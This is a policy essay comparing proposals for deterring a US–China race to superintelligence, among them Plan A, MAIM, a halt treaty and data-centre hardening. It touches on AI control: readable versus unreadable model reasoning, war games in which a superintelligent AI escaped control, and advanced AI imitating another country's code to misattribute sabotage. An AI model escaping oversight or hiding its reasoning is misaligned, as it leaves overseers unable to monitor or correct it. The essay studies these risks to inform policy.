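If the danger comes from accumulated chips, the obvious remedy is to avoid accumulating them. Davidson leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, anyone who resumed racing would have to spend years building hardware before they could move very fast. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas persuading them to scrap existing chips would be much harder.

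Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this alternative, but he still prefers to let compute grow, mainly because an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed. If a new technique turns out to be dangerous, every developer who has learned it can use it again after the treaty ends. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project is glad that compulsory publication would discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to share.

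He also suspects that the risk of losing control comes mostly from changes in how AI systems work, and less from making the same kind of system larger. Plentiful compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Today's models, for example, write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read, but future designs might reason in a form that people can't read and that takes less compute. If the readable method needed ten times as much compute, a developer whose supply was growing tenfold in a year or two could still choose it, while one with a fixed supply would fall far behind by doing so.

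The choice depends heavily on whether governments would destroy the new data centres in a crisis. If they would, Plan A offers more growth and perhaps safer AI, and the extra hardware would not survive the crisis. If they would not, the crisis would be much worse than it would have been without any agreement. Davidson thinks governments are currently unlikely to destroy the data centres, and Kokotajlo accepts that this is a reasonable worry.

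### Codes from the rival, and data centres in third countries

Kokotajlo describes two ways to make a data centre destroyable, and recommends using both, though he thinks either might be enough alone.

One option is to design new chips that work only while they keep receiving a code from the rival country. American chips would need a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other's data centres by no longer sending the code.

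The codes resemble MAIM's expiring chip licences, except that each country alone would control the codes for the other's chips, so a violator could not block the shutdown of its own chips. The shutdown could be done without firing a missile or killing anyone near the data centre.

The country that owns the chips could secretly find a way around the lock, since it has physical possession of them, skilled engineers and years to experiment. Its rival might not discover that the lock had failed until it stopped sending codes and the chips kept running.

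Chips that stop working without a code might, depending on their design, start again when the codes resume. A government could then halt its rival's data centres for a day, which would be a useful warning short of ruining them. But governments would also be tempted to use a mild penalty in ordinary quarrels, and Kokotajlo wants this one to be so drastic that no government uses it in a dispute over tariffs.

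The other method is cruder but harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada, which borders the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's machines. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before an enemy could capture them, so the owner would lose the compute either way.

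He contrasts this with attacking the data centres in Northern Virginia. China would have to fire missiles at the American mainland, close to Washington, and the United States might well respond as it would to the start of a world war. MAIM's advice to build away from cities would reduce some of this danger, but an attack on a remote American site would still be an attack on American territory. Kokotajlo hopes that if the data centres were abroad, destroying them could be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp".

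That may be too hopeful. Chinese soldiers entering Mongolia would be invading a sovereign country that also borders Russia, and American soldiers seizing a site in Canada without permission would be invading a NATO ally. The host's advance consent would make a great difference, but a later government might withdraw it. The owner might also try to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding each country to keep any military forces in or near the country that hosts its sites. Kokotajlo himself says a world war could still follow.

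Politicians who refuse to put data centres where they can be attacked may accept switches inside chips, or the reverse. Kokotajlo says that some people consider it unthinkable to build America's data centres in Mongolia, while others think politicians will never trust a switch inside a chip and will prefer something that soldiers can blow up. Using both methods would also protect each side if one failed, but it would give a reckless leader two ways to cause enormous damage.

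### When a government would use the threat

Kokotajlo describes several situations in which a government might destroy the new data centres. A rival might openly start an intelligence explosion and ignore every demand to stop. It might shut out the inspectors, so nobody could tell what it was doing. Or the two countries might go to war over something else, such as Taiwan, and stop sharing information.

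In the Taiwan case, Plan A differs from MAIM, under which a state attacks because its rival is doing something dangerous with AI. Under Plan A, the data centres might have to be destroyed even though neither side had broken the rules, because two countries at war could no longer trust each other not to race. The threat is therefore partly a punishment for cheating and partly a way to remove the data centres once the agreement has ended.

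In either case, a government would expect to lose its own new data centres in return. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage. He wants the major powers to be able to stop anything that threatens to leave them powerless, but not to have a veto over everything their rivals do with AI. The prospect of such a large loss should deter governments from using the threat except in emergencies.

In the racing game described earlier, sabotage could not deter a state that would be no worse off after losing its project. Plan A should avoid that problem, because a state that raced and lost its new data centres would forfeit years of economic growth. But the government making the threat would suffer similar losses, so it would be less likely to carry out the threat. Plan A could therefore have a harsher penalty that nobody expects to face.

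### Disputes that fall short of an emergency

Most disagreements would be less clear-cut than an open race. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such a system would be very valuable, but it could acquire new abilities after safety researchers had finished testing it. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other by telephone, and China eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

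One essayist, in a critique that the AI Futures Project replied to, objected that Plan A is only half an agreement because it has detailed rules for seeing and destroying compute but none for deciding what the compute may be used for. The critic asked whether the plan would amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Treaties normally narrow what countries have to bargain about. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way.

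The critic also doubted that leaders would accept the risk, because the treaty would create a definite means of crippling their economies, while the danger from a rival's AI is today uncertain and hard to picture. A country that came to depend less on AI chips than the other might gain by triggering mutual destruction for reasons unrelated to safety.

The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better system. They argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute without a set procedure. Kokotajlo expects governments to use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, in less serious cases, and thinks a more formal process might develop over time.

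This is a fair defence of starting with a simple agreement, but such an agreement leaves the parties most exposed to misjudgement in the early years, when they have had the least practice. Kokotajlo's greatest fear about the plan also concerns this period. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve something dangerous by mistake, in which case nobody would use the threat of attack. Formal dispute rules would not prevent such a mistake, though they could give regulators who had doubts time to look again.

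### What the host countries would want

Siting data centres abroad requires willing host countries. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said she might well protest if she were Canadian. Canada would be accepting an enormous complex owned by a potentially hostile power, on the understanding that another power might one day destroy it.

Kokotajlo replied that the plan does not depend on Canada or Mongolia in particular, and negotiators could look for countries that wanted the role. He expects several to volunteer in return for money or other concessions. Mongolia has no AI industry and could easily be left out of the AI boom. As a host, it might bargain for part ownership of the data centres and the right to see what they were doing.

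There is some evidence that Mongolia would be interested. According to Adiya's *Mongolia's AI Data Center Ambition Needs More Than Cold Air*, its government hopes to use the country's cold winters and its solar and wind power to build a data-centre industry. The country currently depends on exporting copper and coal. But the government may not want data centres that are military targets. It would have to consider what the owner, the attacker and Russia would each do in a crisis, and whether tax revenue and influence were worth that risk.

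Electricity would be another difficulty. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement put the capacity of Mongolia's grid at about two gigawatts, a figure taken from an AI chatbot. If that is roughly right, Colossus 2's computing equipment alone would use more than half of that capacity. The AI Futures Project answered that AI on the scale it imagines will need new power stations wherever the data centres are built, so developers might as well build them in Mongolia. That is reasonable for the 2030s, but building them there would make the move slower and more expensive, and the new power stations would be exposed to attack along with the data centres.

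Host governments could also seize or destroy the data centres on their soil, a power that the two main parties might not want to give them. Kokotajlo calls this a huge concession to the host, and thinks it is one reason countries might compete for the role. He expects long arguments about who should have which powers of access and destruction. For example, he would not want North Korea to be able to destroy the world's compute, but he thinks the major powers would need that ability to accept the deal. He considers it very plausible that the talks would fail over such questions.

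Deciding where to put data centres becomes harder as more countries develop advanced AI. Two rivals can each build near the other, but Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go. If some were within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither country could destroy them all without help from its main rival.

### A treaty that halts development instead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that also gathers chips into monitored sites and allows parties to destroy data centres. Unlike Plan A, which would let AI improve for most of the 2030s, the draft treaty would stop the advance towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely.

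The proposed treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be housed at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Colossus 2 has about 92,000 times that much computing power. The threshold follows from the treaty's limits on training, which would require monitoring for runs above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time a cluster of this size would need to reach it:

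- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years.

A cluster just below the threshold could complete a small training run in about a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted work at full speed to reach the size the treaty forbids. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom reach their peak rate in training. A run as large as the one that produced Grok 4 would take such a cluster about a thousand years. The threshold exempts hobbyists and small laboratories while making a forbidden run slow enough for someone to notice.

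Article XII of this treaty lets parties enforce it against a state that is developing dangerous AI, including by destroying the state's data centres. A war over Taiwan would not by itself be a reason to destroy data centres under the treaty, but it might be reason enough under Plan A, because of the hardware that had built up since the deal.

The draft does not require countries to build in remote places or on foreign soil. Enforcement can work without this because every party would know where the declared sites were, and the great powers already have missiles and cyber forces that could reach them. Countries could then keep their data centres at home, without needing a host such as Canada or Mongolia. The drawback is that a strike would land on the violator's own territory, perhaps near a city, with the danger of escalation that Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

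Kokotajlo's main objection to halting AI altogether is that the halt would eventually end, and the race would then resume with safety still unsolved. He says he might change his mind if convinced that governments could keep an agreement to halt stable for decades. He also objects that a covert project could slowly overtake declared developers that had halted, whereas under Plan A they could adjust their pace to stay ahead.

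One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a halt that would be harder to reverse. Governments would scrap many existing chips and dismantle the factories that make advanced ones, along with their equipment. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement if the first one failed. This would achieve the main purpose of MACD in advance, without requiring anyone to destroy a booming economy during a crisis. The AI Futures Project replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main reservation was that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, might bring a decisive one if the world had given up its other chips.

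## The case for protecting data centres, and what governments have adopted

Under both MAIM and Plan A, a state would keep its largest data centres within a rival's reach, on the assumption that the rival would attack only in an emergency. But people who want the sites protected think that rivals are already stealing from American AI companies and that sabotage would follow. A country that lost its data centres at a critical moment might never regain its position.

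Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI make this case at the greatest length. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data-centre builders, and in November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre with former special forces soldiers. They blacked out many passages of the published version and kept most interviewees anonymous, so outsiders can follow their reasoning but check only some of their evidence.

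### Theft first, sabotage second

Harris and Harris judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab". These accounts are hearsay, but other cases are on the public record. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data on the company's cloud servers. Harris and Harris think most companies have since improved their security, but not enough to keep out a determined state.

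American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies have no such limit, so Beijing may at times know more about a company's newest work than Washington does. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead in AI until it secures its developers, because faster American progress would help China at least as much as America.

They particularly fear that when an American company comes close to superintelligence, Chinese agencies will steal the technology needed to build it and then quietly sabotage the company's remaining work, perhaps without its knowledge. Chinese developers would then use the stolen technology to finish building superintelligence themselves. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency (NSA), consider theft followed by sabotage the most likely outcome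 if nothing changes.

This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on sabotage to hold back the leading project and so restore a balance. If the saboteur has already copied the weights, the same attack puts the saboteur ahead. The security gaps that MAIM leaves open to saboteurs would also help a state copy the weights.

An attack could also close a data centre for long enough to matter. On their tour, Harris and Harris asked the data centre's head of security how long the $2 billion site would take to reopen after an attack on one essential part of it. The head of security said at least six months, and perhaps a year. Government powers to obtain replacement parts ahead of other buyers would shorten that. But if American and Chinese developers are only months apart, a single long outage could eliminate the leading country's advantage. That country might never regain its lead if the first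 superintelligence brings lasting dominance, but this claim is disputed. If the claim is wrong, losing six months would be a heavy commercial loss from which the country would recover.

Harris and Harris add that a developer must be able to defend its data centre from attack to keep its weights secure. If an attacker wrecks a highly secure data centre during a race, the owner must either stop work and let the rival pull ahead, or move to an ordinary data centre where spies can reach the weights. In a footnote, they credit Hendrycks with an exception. If two states are only trying to prevent each other from reaching superintelligence, the victim can store a copy of its weights safely and wait, since nobody is pulling ahead. Their argument therefore assumes a continuing race, which MAIM is meant to end.

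### Public services and foreign access

A government could want to protect its data centres even if it thought superintelligence was a fantasy. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the American public sector, where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. More than half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents that act without a human operator, and 60 per cent of the companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure use AI in some form.

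The American Security Project calls the aim of keeping these systems running "continuity of compute". An enemy could want to interrupt them for reasons unrelated to an AI race, such as hindering the armed forces or putting pressure on the public, as Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf suggested. MAIM would set rules for attacks on dangerous AI projects but would not remove those other motives, and a data centre left open to attacks under those rules is also open to attacks made for other reasons.

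There is good evidence that at least one rival has prepared for such attacks. The American Security Project describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water networks. In February 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported with high confidence that the hackers had kept their access for at least five years so that they could disrupt services if a conflict broke out over Taiwan. The FBI found about 200 victims. Data centres depend on the same electricity and water. Hendrycks and Khoja could cite this case to support their prediction that states will have the means of sabotage ready. Supporters of protection instead conclude from it that the access should be closed.

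### How much security, and where

Security specialists often measure a developer's defences against a scale that RAND published in 2024. Level 3 should stop criminal groups, terrorists and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. It requires a completely isolated network for the weights, regular inspection of every device, and formal checks on the design of key hardware. Harris and Harris want level 5 for any project that might produce superintelligence.

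One expert who works with leading developers said that even level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a very large investment. Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams have studied whether owners could upgrade existing data centres to level 5, and their preliminary answer is no. A government that waits for proof that superintelligence is near would therefore start building too late.

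MAIM's proponents hope that a data centre can be closed to terrorists but open to attack by states. In theory, level 3 of the scale would achieve this, but intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back criminal and terrorist groups, which can then use methods that the scale attributes only to states. Keeping such groups out would require many of the measures from levels 4 and 5. If the officials are right, the range of suitable security levels, which Barnett and Scher already thought was narrow, may hardly exist.

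Harris and Harris would put a national project on undeveloped land far from cities, for example in the middle of the United States, where spies would find it harder to approach unnoticed and an attack would harm fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour remote sites, to reduce the harm to people from an attack. The two groups disagree about how much a rival should be able to learn. Harris and Harris worry that local government files and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details about a site, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to see enough of the other's work to be reassured.

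Physical protection ranges from simple additions to a complete redesign. Harris and Harris estimate that one important fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the price of the site. Other measures would change the layout of the whole campus. Because computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a spy may be able to record, designers would have to set the servers well back from the inner and outer walls. More military measures include air defences, drone jamming, and reinforced or underground buildings. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes these as available but costly, and possibly unreliable against a sustained attack by cheap drones.

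Harris and Harris want attacks to be difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate. They do not expect anyone to build an impenetrable data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think the saboteur's identity matters little. Under MAIM, a successful anonymous attack is part of how deterrence works, whereas Harris and Harris would count it as a failure of deterrence.

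### People and parts

Physical defences don't stop spies who work at the site. The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, and cites industry surveys in which insiders cause breaches five times as often as outsiders. Harris and Harris would hire only vetted staff, using private screening firms because official security clearances take too long. They also point out that Chinese nationals make up a large share of researchers at leading American developers, and fear that Beijing will pressure people with family or money in China. Strict vetting could therefore deprive these companies of some of the researchers they depend on, and it would treat many people as suspects because of where they were born.

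The equipment poses a similar problem. American data centres use Chinese-made circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment, and data-centre operators told Harris and Harris that some components have no supplier outside China. A hostile manufacturer could tamper with parts or deliver them late. Inspecting equipment on arrival helps, but it isn't enough protection against a state that controls much of the supply chain. According to a former intelligence official, the only guaranteed defence is to control every stage from the mine to the installed machine. No country is close to doing this, and Harris and Harris expect moving even the critical suppliers to the United States or its allies would take years.

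Their figures for AI chips show why a new factory may not be enough. In early 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a plant in Arizona that could process about 20,000 silicon wafers a month. About 80 per cent were usable, and each wafer yields around 60 H100 chips, so in a year the plant could have made

20,000 × 0.8 × 60 × 12 ≈ 11.5 million chips

if it had made nothing else. That is far more than a five-gigawatt data centre could power. But a bare chip is useless until another factory packages it, which means connecting it to memory and power, and almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity for AI chips was in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion could have stopped the supply even if every chip had started life in Arizona.

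Harris and Harris also want the United States to go on the offensive. Their national project would aim first to delay China's progress, second to secure American research, and third to advance it. Every experienced operator they consulted agreed that a purely defensive project would fail. Harris and Harris consider a deal with Beijing unrealistic for now, partly because Russia broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and China will not discuss its nuclear build-up. Reliable monitoring built into chips might change their minds, but they think it is years away. Until then, they would protect American data centres from sabotage while keeping China's vulnerable to it, an arrangement China would have no reason to accept.

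### Trading permits for security

Companies have a weak incentive to pay for this security. As the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains in a plan from early 2025, the theft of a model harms the whole country as well as its developer, but the developer alone pays for security and risks falling behind competitors that spend less.

The Institute for Progress proposes changing the incentive by linking security to electricity, which developers badly want. The federal government would create "special compute zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. It would speed up permits, help to finance new power stations, and use emergency economic powers to give priority to the zones' orders for turbines and transformers. In exchange, companies would have to meet security standards strict enough to protect against the most capable attackers. Companies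 that invested in security would then build sooner than those that refused, which would make the investment profitable.

Under the plan, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would screen staff, track shipments of equipment and inspect devices before they entered a data centre. Government "red teams", which imitate an enemy to find weaknesses, would regularly test the sites with the most sophisticated attacks known. The plan would start from existing federal standards, though its authors say these would not stop the best attackers.

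The plan mostly concerns theft and barely addresses missiles or drones. It would also make a military attack more rewarding, because it would concentrate computing power in a few zones. A country would have fewer places to guard but would lose far more if an attack succeeded. A five-gigawatt cluster would have been about 50 times the size of the largest in existence when the Institute for Progress published the plan, and it would still be roughly four times the size of Colossus 2.

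The plan would also reduce what the public could learn about the sites. The Institute for Progress suggests classifying some environmental reviews on national security grounds so that lawsuits don't delay construction. Satellite images would still show the buildings, but foreign analysts would lose one public source of information about what a company planned to build and how much power it would use.

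### Spare capacity

If some attacks are bound to succeed, a country can prepare by keeping spare computers. The American Security Project describes the most complete version, in which the owner duplicates the power supply, the cooling and the AI hardware. The second set can be in another data centre in the same region, or hundreds of miles away in case a disaster affects the whole region.

Fully duplicating a one-gigawatt data centre would cost another $38 billion, at Epoch AI's assumed cost per gigawatt, and the copy might sit idle for years. There is also little spare capacity, since only about 1 per cent of American data-centre capacity is vacant, and in May 2026 about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled. The American Security Project estimates that, beyond what the country is already on course to spend by 2030, it needs at least $500 billion more for computing and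 $2 billion more for physical and cyber defences. By that estimate, resilience requires far more spending on extra data centres than on physical and cyber protection.

Reserves work better for services that use finished models than for training new ones. A payment service or an emergency line could switch quickly to another site if its operator had prepared one, but few sites could take over a giant training run. In principle, a government could protect public services with reserves while leaving the largest training sites exposed, which would meet part of the case for protection without ending deterrence. But idle chips reserved for hospitals can also train models, and a rival might not believe that they would never be used that way.

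### At home or abroad

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the Naval War College call data centres "key terrain" in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. In military planning, the term means a place whose capture or loss would give one side a clear advantage. They point to planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, and warn that much of a country's economic activity may come to depend on a few dozen such places. Armed forces would then have to plan to defend them from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

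Vogt and Kollars think China and the United States already have some protection because most of their data centres are on their own territory, where only a very aggressive enemy would bomb them. Data centres in smaller countries are more exposed. They suggest that Russia might seize or attack data centres in northern Europe during a war, and that new sites in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to invade a part of the island that most war plans treat as secondary. In that case the attacker might want to capture the chips intact, which MAIM's escalation ladder leaves out.

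Brookings looks at American companies that build abroad, where electricity and investment may be easier to find. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements for large AI data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brookings warns that a host government can use its own laws to demand data or changes in how a site operates, and that it gains influence over the United States once a company has spent billions there. No agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety either. Brookings proposes deciding which work can go to which country rather than banning such projects, since training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, while answering users' questions works better close to the users.

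This first Brookings paper mainly sets out questions for later ones, and it has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centres. Its list of risks is still a useful check on Plan A. Brookings treats foreign leverage and exposure to attack as risks that a government should try to limit, whereas Plan A would deliberately create both by putting American data centres abroad, within China's reach, to make a treaty credible.

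### What the United States has adopted

The work described so far comes from think tanks, a consultancy and individual scholars, none of whom speak for a government. Official American policy is less developed, but it tends to favour protecting data centres.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (July 2025) calls for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the requirement that these "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice, although it applies to government work, not to every commercial site. The plan also proposes a centre where infrastructure operators can share information about threats to AI, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure*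 (2025).

The government has moved faster on construction than on security. An executive order issued with the plan speeds up federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The American Security Project found that by June 2026 the administration had still not produced the high-security standards the plan called for.

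Existing rules cover only part of the industry. Cloud companies that host federal systems must follow FedRAMP, a federal security programme whose requirements include physical protection and backup capacity. Between 70 and 77 per cent of critical-infrastructure operators are private and outside those rules, and they face a mixture of state laws, industry-specific regulations and voluntary guidelines. A 2024 presidential memorandum names 16 critical sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for managing its risks. AI data centres are not a separate sector, so no single agency leads the response when somebody attacks one. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth sector, with minimum security standards and compulsory incident reporting. Congress has told the Defense Department to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on military data systems and the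 infrastructure that supports them.

Two more recent measures concern AI models rather than buildings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises a June order that sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to leading models. The order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. In September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight:

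1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives the results and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors might discover that a company was running dangerous research, which a worried rival would want to know. But none of the four layers provides for sharing the results with foreign governments, and none covers where data centres are located or how well they could survive an attack.

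The table compares these measures with the main proposals.

| | Status | Location shared with rivals | Hardening or dispersal | Who inspects | Accepts a rival's ability to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | US policy | No | High-security sites for military and intelligence work | No foreign inspectors | No |
| FedRAMP | US rules for federal systems | No | Physical security and backup capacity | Assessors for the US government | No |
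| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary commitment | Not covered | Not covered | Outside auditors, who check controls on models | Not covered |
| Special compute zones | Think-tank proposal | No, and some reviews classified | High security at a few very large sites | US government red teams | No |
| Gladstone AI's national project | Consultancy proposal | As little as possible | New, remote and hardened sites | No foreign inspectors for now | No |
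| MAIM | Researchers' proposal | Yes | States agree not to fortify | Rivals, perhaps through AI inspectors | Yes |
| Plan A | Researchers' proposal | Yes | Sites abroad, chips that a rival can switch off, or both | Each side's inspectors | Yes |

Deliberately keeping data centres vulnerable remains a proposal. The United States has not adopted it, and the Action Plan instead calls for data centres that can resist the strongest states. Most American commercial sites are still vulnerable in practice, because companies have not paid for better protection and the government has not required it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar vulnerability as the default condition.

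Reports about China mostly concern money and secrecy. The state-owned Bank of China has committed a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to AI infrastructure. Harris and Harris cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they knew commercially or nationally sensitive information, and that potential investors had to go through Communist Party officials. Such measures protect people and know-how from foreign intelligence services, but they don't show whether Chinese data centres are becoming harder to attack.

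### How protection looks to a rival

Deterrence theorists reply that a government can frighten its rival by hardening its data centres, even if its purpose is purely defensive. In the racing game described earlier, suppose that a state racing alone gets 4 if its project survives and 1 if the rival disables it. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of disabling the project, racing is worth 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 on average, which is less than the 3 that the state gets if both sides hold back. If air defences and better network security cut that chance to 30 per cent, racing is worth 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.1, which is more than 3, so the threat of attack no longer deters the state from racing.

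Spare capacity can have the same effect without any fortification. If the rival's chance of success stays at 60 per cent but reserve data centres leave the victim with 2.5 instead of 1, racing is again worth 3.1. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a precaution changes the calculation in the same way as preparations to race, so a rival cannot tell the two apart by looking at the precaution alone.

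Some forms of protection should worry a rival less than others. Guarding weights against theft does little to stop a rival from disabling the machines, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends it. Vetting staff keeps out thieves and terrorists, but it also keeps out the rival's saboteurs. Air defences and underground halls are harder to explain as protection against criminals. A hardened American project combined with a campaign to delay China's, which Harris and Harris recommend, would be the most alarming. They foresee the two countries sabotaging each other's projects and say the resulting balance could be unstable.

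Construction time makes the problem worse. If level 5 security requires new buildings, a rival would have a long warning that a project was about to pass out of its reach, because a large data centre can take well over a year to build. That warning would give it the motive for an early attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Harris and Harris accept that their plan could lead to escalation, but answer that the attempt to build superintelligence is probably threatening enough to provoke retaliation against any site, protected or not. The deterrence theorists agree that the attempt is threatening. They argue that a rival has time to watch and negotiate while a site remains exposed, but would have to act against a fortified site before it was finished.

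## The case that exposed data centres would not keep the peace

Many critics of MAIM and Plan A agree that large data centres are easy to attack and that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous, but they doubt that this vulnerability would deter anyone. A threat of attack keeps the peace only if both governments know what would trigger it, believe that the other would carry it out, and expect the fighting to end with that attack.

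### No clear moment to attack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Some of the victim's weapons will very probably survive, and a counterattack will very probably succeed. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand the whole situation. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks four of these features: the unmistakable trigger, the warning, the known attacker and the shared understanding. They consider it uncertain whether MAIM has the other three.

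The lack of a trigger matters more because MAIM threatens preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress. A state that attacks first has to decide when to act without incoming missiles to prompt it.

A developer can hand its AI research over to AI systems a little at a time, and each step may look too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series of personal views by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the problem to fully automated AI research, the red line that Hendrycks suggests. AI's help to researchers will probably increase smoothly. Once AI systems do all the research, a rival has almost no margin for error, because the same systems that write ordinary software could soon be designing a decisive weapon.

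If governments drew the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, they would forbid a lot of ordinary commercial work, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at programming, for example, is usually better at AI research too. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to make the same judgements from whatever its spies could collect.

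Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to admit inspectors, who would make a red line easier to monitor. The MIRI essay calls this circular. A state can't convincingly threaten to punish violations it can't see, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would reveal them. It could threaten other property until the rival gave in, but the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail. Spying might solve this by providing partial information, but the state would then be threatening to attack on suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also makes the difficulty of reliable observation its main objection.

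A red line can deter even if it is vague. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a survey of the arguments on both sides, points out that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down. Russia would still probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would shoot. Delaney adds that a state could show where its limits are by starting with small attacks. The comparison with aircraft makes MAIM look somewhat stronger than it is, because radar operators can see the jet and are unsure only about the response. A government relying on MAIM would also be unsure what its rival had done.

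### Reasons to attack early

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that this uncertainty would make both governments dangerously nervous. Mazarr repeats the argument a year later in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In this account, each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

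A state that gets far enough ahead may be able to use its AI to block an attack, which would make its rival's deterrent useless. The leader therefore has a reason to rush through the period when it is still vulnerable, and the state behind has a reason to attack before that period ends. The lagging state may act on weak evidence, because by the time it has solid evidence it could be too late to attack.

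Engineers who expect sabotage may mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack. Even a victim who correctly identifies sabotage may blame the wrong state, because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. In his survey, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little chance of competing in AI by other means. If Russia did so and made the attack look Chinese, the American response under MAIM's escalation ladder would be aimed at China.

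The limited evidence on how people behave in this situation all comes from exercises. The MIRI essay describes tabletop games in which players representing China and the United States often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and the arrangement was fairly stable. That outcome is better than the RAND analysis warns of and worse than Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group had run about 100 war games, in which the two countries quite often agreed to shut down their AI projects. They usually did so too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. Players risk nothing in a game, so neither set of results is strong evidence of what a real president would do.

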